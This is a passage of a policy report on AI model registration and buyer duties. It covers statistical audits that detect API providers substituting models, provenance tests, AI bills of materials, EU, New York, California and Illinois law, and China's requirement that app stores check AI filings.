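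One approach is to compare the service's answers statistically with those of the genuine model. Model Equality Testing collects answers from both and tests whether the two sets could have come from the same source. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) instead ranks the service's answer to a question among many answers from the genuine model. If the service runs the genuine model, its answers should be equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking.

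Another approach is to identify a model from its answers. LLMmap sends a fixed set of questions and finds the known model whose answers are most similar. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues used it on three of the shadow APIs, each offering eight models. In 11 of the 24 cases, the answers matched a model other than the one advertised. Two of the services that advertised GPT-5 gave answers most like those of GLM-4, a small Chinese model.

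The researchers also tried both methods on six services they had set up themselves, three honest and three dishonest. LLMmap wrongly flagged the honest ones in 3 per cent of trials and missed the dishonest ones in 5 per cent. Model Equality Testing's error rates were about 5 and 19 per cent respectively. Whether these rates are low enough depends on how common cheating is. If 10 suppliers in 1,000 cheat, LLMmap would catch nine or ten of them and also flag about 30 honest ones. If 500 cheat, as seems possible among shadow APIs, it would catch 475 and flag 15 honest ones. Where cheating is rare, a failed test is therefore a good reason to question a supplier but not to fine it.

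Passing the test doesn't prove much either. All three services sold a model as Gemini-2.5-flash, and LLMmap recognised it as that model. Yet it answered only about 37 per cent of questions from medical licensing exams correctly, against 84 per cent for Gemini-2.5-flash bought from Google. The researchers couldn't establish why.

A supplier could also cheat on only some requests, and honest suppliers differ in ways that look like cheating. They choose how random a model's answers are, for instance, and they add hidden instructions of their own. *API-TAIL* (2026), a test from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to separate the two. The auditor runs the advertised model on its own computer and works out how surprising each answer would be if that model had written it:

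score = (actual surprise − expected surprise) ÷ standard deviation

The auditor then adjusts the randomness setting until the scores average about zero. This removes differences that affect every answer, because those are usually innocent. Finally, it counts the answers that still score above 3 and suspects cheating if there are more than honest set-ups normally produce.

On 26 services presumed honest, the test raised a false alarm at most 6.9 per cent of the time. When a different model wrote one answer in ten, the test detected it with 200 requests at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. Older statistical tests, adjusted to the same range of honest settings, did not detect substitution at that rate on short answers. An audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges and took a few minutes on one specialised chip.

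The test did worst at detecting an older release of the same model, hosted by the developer itself. When that release supplied one answer in ten, the test never detected it under ordinary user settings, even with 400 requests. This matters to a customer paying for the newer version, but less for a duty on buyers, because the older release would often be in the same registered family. Substitutes from other developers were much easier to detect. The more serious limitation is that the auditor needs the weights of the advertised model. The test therefore works for open-weight models but not for Claude or GPT, where an auditor would have to compare answers with those from the developer's own service.

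Hardware could give better evidence. Some chips have a protected area that can produce a signed report of the software and files loaded into it, and *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* evaluates this as a way to prove which model is running. If the report included the fingerprint of the weights, a buyer could compare it with the register without seeing the file. But suppliers would have to use such chips and share the reports, and the least trustworthy suppliers presumably wouldn't.

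### Testing where a model came from

If a derivative model can rely on its parent's registration, a buyer may want to test whether the claimed parent is the real one. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test based on the observation that further training usually changes a model only a little. The test measures how often the derivative model and its claimed parent give the same output, and compares this with how often the parent and unrelated models do.

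*Stemma*, a 2026 paper by Zhang, Safronov and Martin at Oxford, describes a later method. It uses multiple-choice questions that the parent consistently and confidently gets wrong and that an unrelated model usually answers differently. Shared mistakes are better evidence of a common origin than shared correct answers, which unrelated models may also give. In one example, the researchers picked 40 such questions for a Qwen model. A version that its developer had trained further gave the same answer to 39 of them. A smaller Qwen model with a different origin matched on 10, the number expected from guessing among four options.

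The researchers tested *Stemma* on 770 pairs of models, of which 98 were related. With the cut-off set so that 1 per cent of unrelated pairs were wrongly flagged as related, it identified 87.8 per cent of the related ones. Four earlier methods identified between 7 and 19 per cent. One of these, LLMmap, identified about 10 per cent, so a method that is good at recognising a known model may be poor at recognising its descendants. Part of the gap arose because the researchers put the questions to the two models in different ways. When they used the same plain format for both, the best earlier method identified 81.6 per cent and *Stemma* 89.8 per cent.

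These results are impressive, but it is hard to say how well they would carry over to a register. The largest models tested had 14 billion weights, far fewer than the models a register is meant to cover. The researchers also assumed that nobody was trying to evade the test, and they acknowledge that a seller who knew where the questions came from could retrain a model to answer them differently. They say nobody should use the method as the sole basis for enforcement.

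A buyer who does not know where a model came from would have to compare it with every registered model, and each comparison adds a chance of a false match. With 50 registered models and a 1 per cent chance of a false match each time, an unrelated model would match at least one of them about 40 per cent of the time, if the errors were independent. The test is therefore better at checking a claim that a model came from a particular parent than at finding an unknown parent.

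Few buyers would run these tests themselves, and it would be wasteful if they all did. A registry office or an industry laboratory could test each popular service once and publish the result. Developers could help by preparing a set of questions when they register a model. Preparing the questions took the Oxford team about four and a half minutes per model. The office would have to keep the questions secret, or sellers would train their models to pass.

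### Ingredient lists

Many products contain several models. A customer-service program might use one to understand speech, another to write replies and a third to check them, and each could come from a different developer. The buyer can't look them up without knowing what they are. Software companies can already provide a software bill of materials, which lists a program's components so that customers can find out whether they are affected when one turns out to have a flaw. An AI bill of materials would also list the models, ideally with their identifiers, their fingerprints and the models they were derived from.

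Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) proposed an "agent bill of materials" in August 2026, after a workshop with 25 people from AI companies, universities, regulators and standards bodies. It would list the models used by an AI agent, meaning a system that acts on its own, for instance by buying things or signing contracts. It would also list the tests run on the models or the agent, and the company that provides the agent. A third-party registry would hold this list in a profile that also records which person or organisation the agent acts for and what the agent is allowed to do.

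Unlike the buyer duty, the proposal is voluntary. Anyone dealing with an agent could ignore the profile, check only that the agent has an identifier, or ask for particular details, depending on how much was at stake. The system could start with existing technical standards, without a new law or government body. It would also track an agent's ancestry, because agents, like models, can be copied, split into different versions or merged.

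The list's main attraction for a buyer duty is that software could read it. A company's purchasing system could look up every model in a product and repeat the search each night at almost no cost, so the company would find out if a model lost its registration. If Cursor had supplied such a list with Composer 2, its customers wouldn't have needed somebody to intercept its traffic to learn which models it used.

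But the supplier writes the list and could lie, or could unknowingly repeat errors and omissions from its own supplier's list. The buyer duty would probably have to require each company in the chain to pass on an accurate list, with penalties for those that didn't. A buyer that had checked every model on the list could then reasonably be treated as having met its duty, even if the list later turned out to be wrong.

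## Which AI registration laws exist in Europe and the United States?

Neither the European Union nor the United States requires ordinary businesses to check a register before using an AI model, whereas China requires app stores to check official filings. An EU rule will require public bodies to check a register from December 2027, but it covers AI systems rather than models. New York is registering large developers, while California and Illinois mostly require developers to publish information.

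| Law | Who files or publishes | What it covers | What a buyer can look up | Duty on buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU database | Companies that supply high-risk systems, and public bodies that use them | AI systems for sensitive uses | Most entries | Public bodies only |
| EU notification rule | Developers | Models trained with more than 10^25 operations | A list of models | None |
| New York RAISE Act | Developers with revenue above $500 million and a model above 10^26 operations | The developer | A list of developers, and documents on their websites | None |
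| California SB 53 | Large developers | Safety plans and reports on models | Documents on developers' websites | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers | Much the same, plus audits | Much the same | None |
| US Senate draft | Not known | The most advanced models | Not known | None reported |

### The European database

The EU's AI Act distinguishes between models and systems. A system is a finished product, such as a program that ranks job applicants, and it may contain several models. The Act classifies a system as high-risk mainly because of its use. Sensitive uses include hiring, policing, marking exams, scoring people's credit and deciding on public benefits.

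*Article 49*, in the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the EU AI Act, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to register themselves and their systems in an EU database before bringing the systems to market. A provider is the company that develops a system or puts its name on it. Providers must also register a system used in one of the Act's high-risk areas even if they have concluded that the system itself is not high-risk, for instance because it only does a small preparatory task.

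The public part of the database is meant to be free, searchable and readable by software, according to a recital (an explanatory passage) reproduced by the Future of Life Institute. A purchasing system could therefore check it automatically. But the public part leaves out systems for law enforcement, migration and border control, which go into a closed section, and those for critical infrastructure, which go into national registers.

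The provider also has to describe the system's purpose and inputs, give its status and the countries where it is available, and attach the instructions for use. It doesn't have to name the model inside the system, which is what a buyer of models would most want to know. Two recruitment programs could run on the same model without anyone being able to tell from their entries.

Suppose a city council and a supermarket chain both want to buy the same program for ranking job applicants. Under Article 26(8) of the EU AI Act, the council must not use the program if it isn't in the EU database, and must tell the provider or distributor that it is missing. If the program is listed, the council must register itself, select the program and record how it will use it. The supermarket doesn't have to check the database, though it may record its use voluntarily. It still has other duties under the Act,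 such as following the program's instructions and having competent people oversee it.

The rule for the council is very close to what Hadfield and her co-authors want for everyone, but its penalties may be weak. Each member state decides to what extent its public bodies can be fined for breaking the Act, so in some countries the only European ban on using an unregistered system may carry no fine. A rejected job applicant might still cite the missing registration in court.

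Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a private company that buys an ordinary AI system and changes its purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties, including registration. For example, a supermarket that used a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants would probably count as the provider of a high-risk system and have to register it.

### What importers and distributors check

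The AI Act also has a chain of checks between the provider and the buyer, which comes from European product-safety law. Under Article 23, a company that imports a high-risk system must verify that:

- the provider has carried out the required assessment of the system;
- the provider has written the technical documentation;
- the system carries the CE mark (the EU's sign that a product meets its rules), a declaration of conformity and instructions;
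- the provider has appointed a representative in the EU.

Under Article 24, a distributor must check the mark, the declaration and the instructions, and whether the provider and importer have met some of their own duties, such as putting their names on the product.

Neither list includes looking in the database, so an importer could complete all four checks on a system that its provider had never registered. If the importer knew that the entry was missing, it would arguably have to hold the system back, because Article 23 forbids it to sell a system that it has good reason to think breaks the Act. But it has no duty to check whether the entry exists. The omission seems odd, since looking up an entry would take less time than any of the other checks.

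### Notification of the most capable models

Article 52 of the Act contains the rule closest to a register of models. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the main threshold in the 2024 register design. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model doesn't pose such a risk, and the Commission can also classify a model this way on its own initiative.

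The Commission must publish and update a list of these models, subject to trade secrecy. It can fine a developer that fails to notify it, and it can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These powers resemble the power to remove a model from Hadfield's register, but they apply to the developer. A business that keeps using a model whose developer never notified the Commission does not break the notification rules.

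*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the AI Act may cover models that a company uses only internally, so the duty may begin before there are any customers. The question became pressing after OpenAI reported that an internal research model had played the broadest confirmed role in the July attack on Hugging Face. If Andrš is right, the European rule could cover such models, which a duty on buyers would miss.

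### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law's most important effect was to delay the rules on high-risk systems, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains. It took effect on 27 July, six days before most of those rules were due to apply. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems such as the recruitment program, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that forms part of a regulated product such as a machine.

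The ban on public bodies using unregistered systems therefore starts sixteen months late, as do the checks by importers and distributors. The delay doesn't affect the notification rule for general-purpose models, which has applied since August 2025.

In the Omnibus, the Commission also proposed that providers who judge their own systems not to be high-risk should no longer have to register them. That would have removed the easiest way for outsiders to see who was claiming the exemption. The final law changes the registration requirement but keeps it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2026).

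### New York's register of developers

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is the first of the American laws covered here to include a register. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 but complained that the bill was not specific enough. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) recounts how the amendments she signed in March 2026 brought it closer to California's law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

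The registration rule is in a section that the New York State Senate publishes as *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026). A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, even partly, unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. The definitions are in the New York State Legislature's text of the Act:

- a frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 operations;
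- a large frontier developer is a company that has trained or begun training such a model and that, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

The Act's total includes the original training and any later training that a developer applies to an existing model, which settles a question raised by Cursor's use of Kimi. The company that did the further training in the earlier example therefore seems to have trained a frontier model.

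The disclosure statement is mostly about ownership. The developer gives its business names, its addresses and three contacts. A private company lists everyone who owns 5 per cent or more, or did in the past five years, while a public company lists only owners of 50 per cent or more. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if something important changes. The statement includes almost nothing that Hadfield wants on a register. Developers don't have to report computing power, training data or even the names of their models.

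However, the statement must contain "all the information required by the office", which seems to let officials ask for a list of models without a new law.

AI developers register with New York's new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), according to the governor's announcement, which WRFA reported in *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026). DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November, and developers have until 1 January to register. Between those dates, the state attorney general announced a new unit to enforce the RAISE Act and was hiring for it, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

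### Fines and secrecy in New York

DIGIT can fine a developer $1,000 for each day that it fails to file or leaves false information uncorrected, and can claim any unpaid costs. A developer that failed to register for a year would owe $365,000 in fines. For the smallest company that has to register, that is about 0.07 per cent of revenue, compared with the 4 per cent fine in the earlier hypothetical.

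The attorney general can seek much larger penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, when a large developer fails to publish or transmit a required document, lies about catastrophic risk, doesn't report an incident or breaks its own safety plan. It isn't clear whether a registration counts as a required document. If it does, the possible penalty for not registering is much higher, though $1 million is still small for these companies.

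Smaller developers of frontier models must also publish basic reports and report serious incidents within 72 hours, but the attorney general can fine only large developers.

DIGIT will publish the list of developers that have filed, without their contacts. A New York business will therefore be able to check whether a developer has registered, but not whether a particular model has. The Act also requires developers to publish a report on their websites for each new frontier model, giving its release date, intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. Large developers must add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. They may remove trade secrets, but must describe what kind of information they removed and why.

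The more sensitive reports go only to the state. They cover safety incidents and the risks of models that developers use internally, and the public can't get them through freedom-of-information requests. DIGIT will publish anonymous totals every year from 2028.

New York registers only the company but makes many of the facts about a model public, which is roughly the reverse of Hadfield's confidential register of models.

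The wording of the daily fine might worry customers, but a bank that ran a downloaded model on its own computers would have a good defence, and I doubt that the legislature meant to cover it. The fine applies if "any person" develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model" without a disclosure on file, and the Act defines a person to include companies and partnerships, so the bank could look like an operator. But the clause refers to a disclosure "as required by this section", and the section requires one only from large frontier developers.

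Buyers may start checking their vendors even if the law doesn't require it. Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law* predicts that the Act will affect most businesses only indirectly, through these checks.

### California and Illinois

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It requires leading developers to publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents within 15 days, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Its rules on safety plans and model reports are identical to New York's, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* points out. Unlike New York's law, SB 53 does not require developers to register.

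A missing report on a developer's website is as hard for a buyer to interpret as a missing entry on a register, but a register at least gives the buyer one place to look and an official responsible for it.

Under two laws from 2026, California will create a commission on AI standards and a register of certified independent auditors, rather than of AI models. The register must be working by 1 January 2029. De Boer notes in *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws* that neither law bans or audits models yet. If developers began to share audit reports, buyers could use the register to check the auditors' credentials.

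Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027. Chip Dispatch describes it as similar to California's law, but with independent audits of whether developers comply. The audits could catch false statements, but customers still wouldn't have an official list to search.

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends the three states' general approach, arguing that AI changes too fast for detailed rules and that regulation should start with compulsory transparency. Hadfield makes much the same argument for registration.

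### The draft in the Senate

The United States has no federal register of AI models. Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar have negotiated over a Senate draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models. Stan, citing Reuters, says a company could challenge such a decision in federal court. By mid-September the negotiators had not published a text and were still arguing about how much power the government should have and who would run the safety tests.

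The draft seems to have made little progress since. In late October, Levy (2026) wrote in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that Congress was doing little to regulate AI and that the states were filling the gap.

The provision overriding state AI laws may matter most for registration. If Congress passed a broad version, New York could lose its register soon after opening it, and nothing in the reported terms would replace it. A narrower version might leave the register in place, since a list of company names and owners hardly interferes with federal safety tests.

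### What would turn these laws into a buyer duty

The EU is closest to requiring businesses to use only registered AI models. Its legislators could change a few words of Article 26(8) of the AI Act to extend it from public bodies to every business that uses a high-risk system. This would still only require them to check systems, not models. To cover models, legislators would also have to forbid businesses to use a model trained with more than 10^25 operations unless it was on the Commission's list. The list would then need an identifier for each model, and officials would need a deadline for adding new ones. Without a deadline, a developer could notify the Commission on time and still lose customers because an official was slow.

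New York's closest equivalent to a model registry is its public list of developers. The legislature would have to ban the use of frontier models from developers that should be on the list but aren't, and penalize customers who break the ban. It would also have to decide how to treat smaller companies. A developer with revenue of $400 million and a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations can lawfully stay off the list, so a buyer would need to know the seller's revenue as well as how much computation was used to train its model. Dropping the revenue threshold would make the buyer's check simpler, but start-ups would then have to register.

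California could create a register, or it could instead forbid businesses to use a frontier model whose developer hasn't published the required report. A business would only need to find the report, but no official would have confirmed that it was complete. Illinois could let businesses use only recently audited models. Businesses would learn more from an audit than from a register entry, and the rule would be closer to a licence, because an auditor would have to be satisfied before a business could lawfully use the model.

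The closest federal equivalent is the government's power to choose its own suppliers, which binds agencies rather than businesses in general. If the Senate draft became law, Congress could add a ban on using any model that the government had blocked. Buyers would find this easier than checking a register, since they would only have to check a short list of forbidden models. But a model that nobody had examined would be lawful by default, which Hadfield's proposal is meant to prevent.

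## What happens when app stores must check the register?

Since January 2023, Chinese law has required app stores to check the official filings of the AI services they distribute. Unlike the register that Hadfield and her colleagues want, the Chinese list is partly meant for censorship, and officials can test a product before listing it. But the stores' job is much the same, so China is the best place to see how well such checks work.

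### Filing and registration

China's rules on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, require official procedures for services that have "public opinion attributes" or a "capacity for social mobilization", meaning roughly that they could sway what people think or get many of them to act together. *What is China's AIGC Filing?* (Sabio, 2026) lists translation tools, coding assistants and even AI functions in cars among the products that may fall under the rules. Sabio wrote the guide for AppInChina, a consultancy that earns money by helping foreign companies file, so the guide may lean towards caution.

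A company that runs its own model has to *file* with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator. A company whose app only calls a model that somebody else has filed has to *register* with the CAC's local office, which is easier. Suppose a company wants to launch an app that answers tourists' questions. By Sabio's account, what it needs depends on where the answers come from:

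| Where the answers come from | What the company needs |
|---|---|
| A filed model, through an API | Local registration |
| A filed model, with the company's own instructions added | Usually local registration |
| An open-weight model on the company's own computers | Full filing |
| A model that the company has trained further | Full filing |
| An overseas model that nobody has filed in China | Full filing, which may be impractical |
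| Any model, if only the company's employees use the app | Generally nothing |

A full filing in China is in effect closer to a licence than to Hadfield's registration, although the Chinese term for filing, *bei'an*, means putting something on record. The company has to explain where its training data came from and submit a safety assessment with test results, including tests of questions the model must refuse and questions it must not refuse. Officials may then try the product themselves, and if a safeguard described in the paperwork is missing, the company may have to do substantial work before it can go on. The process can take several months.

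A company that builds on a filed model avoids most of this, so it has a strong reason to ask whether its supplier has filed. This gives China some of the effect of a duty on buyers.

China's list covers services rather than weights files, and anyone who offers a further-trained copy of a model to the public generally has to file it, however little computing power the training took. The European Commission's test would usually treat the same copy as unchanged. The Chinese rule is easier to apply, but officials may have to examine nearly the same model many times.

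By 31 October 2026, companies had filed 1,245 services and registered 955 apps or functions, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Announcement on Filed Generative AI Services, September to October 2026*. The notice also restates the rule that an app already on the market must show the model's name and its filing or registration number, either prominently in the app or on the product's details page.

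Anyone can therefore find the number and look it up. A missing number is also a stronger warning sign in China than it would be under Hadfield's scheme. The Chinese rules depend on whether the public can use a service, not on how much computing power was used to train its model, so small models are not exempt. A Chinese store that finds a public chatbot without a number can be fairly sure that something is wrong.

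### What the law requires of app stores

The main duty for app stores is in the Chinese central government's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022). "Deep synthesis" is the official term for technology that generates or edits text, images, sound or video, including question-and-answer dialogue, so it covers chatbots. Under Article 13, app stores must review apps before listing them and check the security assessments and filings of deep synthesis services. If a service breaks the rules, the store must act promptly, for example by refusing the app, warning the developer, suspending the service or removing it.

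The provisions took effect seven months before the generative AI rules, so their drafters had algorithm filings in mind, a separate procedure that many AI services also have to complete. In practice, stores now check generative AI filings as well.

The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in force since September 2025, require AI services to label what they generate and give app stores a second duty. Under Article 7, a store reviewing an app must ask the developer whether the app offers AI generation and, if it does, verify the developer's materials on labelling. A developer who falsely answers no would avoid this check unless the store noticed.

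Neither text requires a store to find out which model an app actually uses. A store that asked for a filing number, compared it with the official list and kept a record would probably comply. The provisions also don't set a specific fine for a store that doesn't check. Article 22 leaves punishment to other laws, with heavier penalties if the consequences are serious.

The government can also put pressure on stores because they have to submit their own business details to the CAC. Qu reported in *Apple missing from China's list of 26 registered app stores* that the first list of stores to do so included Huawei's, Xiaomi's and Samsung's but not Apple's.

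### Apple removes more than 100 apps

At the start of August 2023, two weeks before the generative AI rules took effect, Apple removed more than 100 apps from its Chinese store in one day. Shen reported in *Apple removes over a hundred ChatGPT-like apps in China* that one of them, ChatGAi Plus, had ranked ninth on the store's paid app chart.

Apple told developers that the apps included "content that is illegal in China". Gizmodo's *Apple Removes Dozens of AI Apps From Chinese App Store* quotes a more detailed notice, published by the developer of OpenCat, an app for using ChatGPT. Apple wrote that OpenCat was associated with ChatGPT, "which does not have requisite permits to operate in China". Apple mentioned a licence from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, rather than the CAC filing that matters most today.

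This episode supports one of the main arguments for using gatekeepers. OpenAI had no permit and the Chinese authorities had little power over it, but Apple could cut off many of the apps built on OpenAI's model within a day, faster than any fine could work.

Apple's removals are much weaker evidence that stores will find unregistered AI by themselves. Apple described them in its notice as "pursuant to orders by the Chinese government", according to TechNode. The generative AI rules weren't in force then, so Apple can't have been comparing apps with today's list.

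The removals were also rather indiscriminate. They included Spark, a chatbot that the Chinese company iFlytek had built on its own model. Spark returned about 12 hours later, after what iFlytek called an update. Baidu's rival chatbot, which then required an invitation code, stayed in the store throughout. TechNode also cites a Chinese newspaper, whose source close to the regulators blamed the way the apps collected and used data. Developers could easily have been unsure what they had to fix.

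### The campaign of 2026

In April 2026 the CAC began a national campaign against the misuse of AI. Its first targets included missing filings and registrations, weak content filters, deliberately corrupted training data and missing labels. Xinhuanet's *CAC Carries Out First Phase of Campaign Against AI Application Irregularities* (2026) reports that by early July officials had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products, including websites, apps and AI agents. They had also acted against 26,000 accounts, removed over six million pieces of content and taken down nine open-source datasets.

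During this phase, Huawei added a special review of generative AI filings and labels to its app store. By September, the Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO and Vivo stores had tightened their vetting of developers and were rechecking apps they had already listed, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). Rechecking matters because an app may have been listed before the rules existed, or its model may have changed since it was listed.

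Xinhua's report also gives newer totals of more than 2,400 websites and apps, 49,000 accounts and 5.61 million pieces of content. These seem to cover only the second phase, which focused on false information, impersonation, violent or vulgar material and harm to children.

The 14,000 products don't show that most Chinese AI was unregistered, because they include products with other faults and the CAC hasn't published a breakdown. If one in ten lacked a filing or registration, that would be 1,400 products, almost as many as the 1,586 services and apps on the official list at the end of June. If nine in ten did, it would be 12,600. Even an exact number wouldn't show how many unregistered products the officials missed, or how many the stores had caught without their help.

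The pressure seems to have had some effect on registrations. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) puts the total at 435 at the end of 2025. Local offices added 163 in the first half of 2026 and 357 in the next four months, so the monthly rate more than tripled, from about 27 to 89. Some of this growth would have happened anyway as more companies added AI to their apps, but the increase seems too fast for that to be the whole explanation.

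### Apple's filing page

Apple had to file as well. In July 2026 the CAC announced that seven AI services that run on phones had completed filing, including Apple Intelligence, the set of AI features built into Apple's devices.

In November Apple added a page for Chinese compliance to App Store Connect, where developers submit their apps. According to TechNode's *Apple adds generative AI compliance filings to App Store Connect in China* (2026), the page covers chatbots, image and video generators, and tools that edit voices or faces. Developers must provide the information when they submit a new app, and by 31 January 2027 for existing apps.

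That is four years after Article 13 took effect. Apple may well have asked some developers for documents before then, but it evidently hadn't collected them from everyone in this form. Another government that passes a similar law shouldn't expect systematic checks to follow immediately.

The page does address one obvious way to cheat, which is to display the filing number of a well-known model without using it, much as an unauthorised worker might borrow somebody else's details to pass E-Verify. Developers who use another company's technology may have to give Apple an authorisation or usage agreement as well as the filing information. A cheat would then have to forge a contract, which is riskier than copying a number from a public list.

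### What the stores don't see

The largest gap is internal use. A Chinese bank generally doesn't need to file anything if its employees use an unfiled model to assess loans, because the public can't use the service, but it does if it puts a chatbot on its website for customers. Hadfield's buyer duty is meant to cover both uses, and much business use looks like the first. The Chinese experience is therefore most informative about consumer products and provides little evidence about whether companies would check the models they use internally.

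An app store also sees only the app, not the model, which usually runs on a remote server. A developer could pass review with a registered model and switch to another the next day without changing anything on the user's phone.

Apple has faced a similar trick outside China. It revised its review guidelines in October 2026, partly in response to apps that use AI to make fake nude images of real people. IT Home's *Apple's New App Store Rules Take Effect* (2026) explains that one new rule bans developers from hiding a function during the review and turning it on afterwards, and that those who do may lose their app and their account. The rule gives developers a reason not to cheat, but Apple still has to catch them, and a hidden change of model is harder to notice than a new feature that makes fake nude images.

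Users can also bypass the store, because many chatbots work in a web browser, where Apple and Huawei don't review them. The Chinese rules do cover websites, and the state can block foreign ones, but people can use a VPN, which routes their traffic through another country. Removing an app from a store also doesn't normally delete it from phones that already have it. A store check is therefore a poor way to stop people from using a model that suddenly turns out to be dangerous. Blocking requests to the model would work much better.

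### Separating the check from the censorship

The Chinese government openly seeks to control content. Article 1 of its deep synthesis provisions says one of their purposes is to promote the "Core Socialist Values", and Article 4 requires services to follow the "correct political direction". The provisions also forbid using these services to produce information that harms the nation's image. Even who must file depends on influence over public opinion.

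Michael Caster of the free-expression group Article 19 predicted in 2023 that the Chinese Communist Party would use the generative AI rules for censorship and surveillance, as it had used earlier rules. Yaqiu Wang of Human Rights Watch thought that regulators could probably already punish AI companies for subversive content, but that the rules would make doing so much simpler.

The check does not depend on any of this. The store compares a number with a list, and it would do the same if the register entry recorded a model's computing power instead of its answers about politics. Under Hadfield's proposal, a model's political opinions would not affect whether its developer could register it.

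Once every app store checks the same list, officials can make an app disappear from all of them by deleting one entry. One government could build the system for safety, and a later one could use it against a chatbot it disliked. A legislature could reduce this danger by listing the only grounds for removing an entry and letting the developer appeal to a court before the removal takes effect, except in an emergency. This would slow the removal of a dangerous app, but probably not by much if emergencies were exempt.

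Politics also affects how much one can learn from the results. Apple obeyed quickly in China, where defying the government would put its business there at risk, but in the United States a store that objects to a new duty can go to court before complying.

### Would it work with Apple and Google?

Most phones outside China get their apps from Apple or Google. A government that wanted stores to check AI models would therefore have to supervise only two companies to cover most of the market, compared with 26 on the first Chinese list.

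Apple can change the behaviour of even a large AI developer. Earlier in 2026, Apple warned xAI that it would remove the Grok chatbot from its store if xAI kept letting people use it to make sexualised fake images. IT Home reports that Apple approved an updated version only after xAI had added safeguards. Apple did this under its own rules, without any register.

Apple has less control over apps in the European Union, where the law requires it to allow other ways of distributing them. It applies some of its safety rules to those apps, such as the ban on facilitating human trafficking, but a developer could still try a less careful store.

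The web is the more serious problem, as the developer from the earlier example shows. It had sales of $100 million a year, $20 million of them to the public, and registering would have cost it $2 million. If half of the public sales came through phone apps and it lost them all, it would lose $10 million of sales and $5 million of profit, so it would register. But it can ask those customers to use its website instead. If more than 60 per cent of them did, it would lose less than $2 million of profit, so staying off the register would make more money. It would also save any commission the stores charged. So the rule might work for an app that people use casually and drop when it becomes inconvenient, but not for a chatbot they rely on every day.

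App store checks would hardly affect the $80 million that the same developer earns from businesses, because businesses mostly reach models through API providers and cloud hosts. Those companies would need their own duty to check the register.

Checking the register needn't be much work for app stores if developers supplied lists of the AI models in their apps that software could check against it. But if a model wasn't registered, Apple's reviewers would find it as hard as a business buyer would to tell whether it was really too small to need registering. China avoids that problem only by making nearly everyone file.

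### Age checks and the American courts

American states have begun to give app stores legal duties, and the resulting lawsuits are the closest thing to a test of whether a requirement to check an AI register would survive in court. The Texas App Store Accountability Act requires stores to verify the age of every user and get a parent's consent before someone under 18 downloads an app or buys something in it. Developers must state which of four age groups their app suits.

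Federal judge Robert Pitman blocked the law in December 2025, just before it was due to take effect, because he thought it probably violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. He compared it to making every bookstore check the age of every customer at the door. *Supreme Court lets Texas app age verification law stay in effect* (Cobler and Nguyen, 2026) reports that in late May 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, let the state enforce the law for the time being.

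In a fuller order on 4 June, the Fifth Circuit found that Texas had made "a strong showing" that it was likely to win, and suspended Pitman's ruling for the whole appeal. One of the three judges, Catharina Haynes, agreed only with the sentence that granted the suspension. On 6 July Justice Samuel Alito rejected two requests to block the law, each in a one-sentence order, as ABC News' *Supreme Court won't block state from enforcing age verification law* (2026) reports.

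Texas could therefore enforce the law while it waited for the Fifth Circuit, which was due to hear the appeal in early August. These orders are only predictions of who will win, and other appeals courts don't have to follow the Fifth Circuit. Utah and Louisiana had passed similar laws that weren't yet in effect in July.

A duty to check AI models would avoid some of the objections to the Texas law. One of the groups that sued, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, complains that people have to hand over personal data to use the internet. A store that checked models would ask developers for an identifier and need nothing from its customers. Once the store had found the model's entry in the register, both adults and children could download the app.

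In another respect the AI rule might be harder to defend than the Texas law. It would resemble a law that let bookstores sell only books whose publishers had filed a form with the government, and American courts have long been hostile to requiring official clearance before publication. Texas can also argue that it is protecting children, which courts tend to take seriously, whereas a register would limit what adults can download. The government's best reply would be that the form covers computing power and security, not what the model says. That defence would not work for China's version, because its filing process tests which questions a model refuses to answer.

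The stores might also invoke Section 230, the federal law that shields online services from liability for what other people publish through them.

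## What does vehicle titling show?

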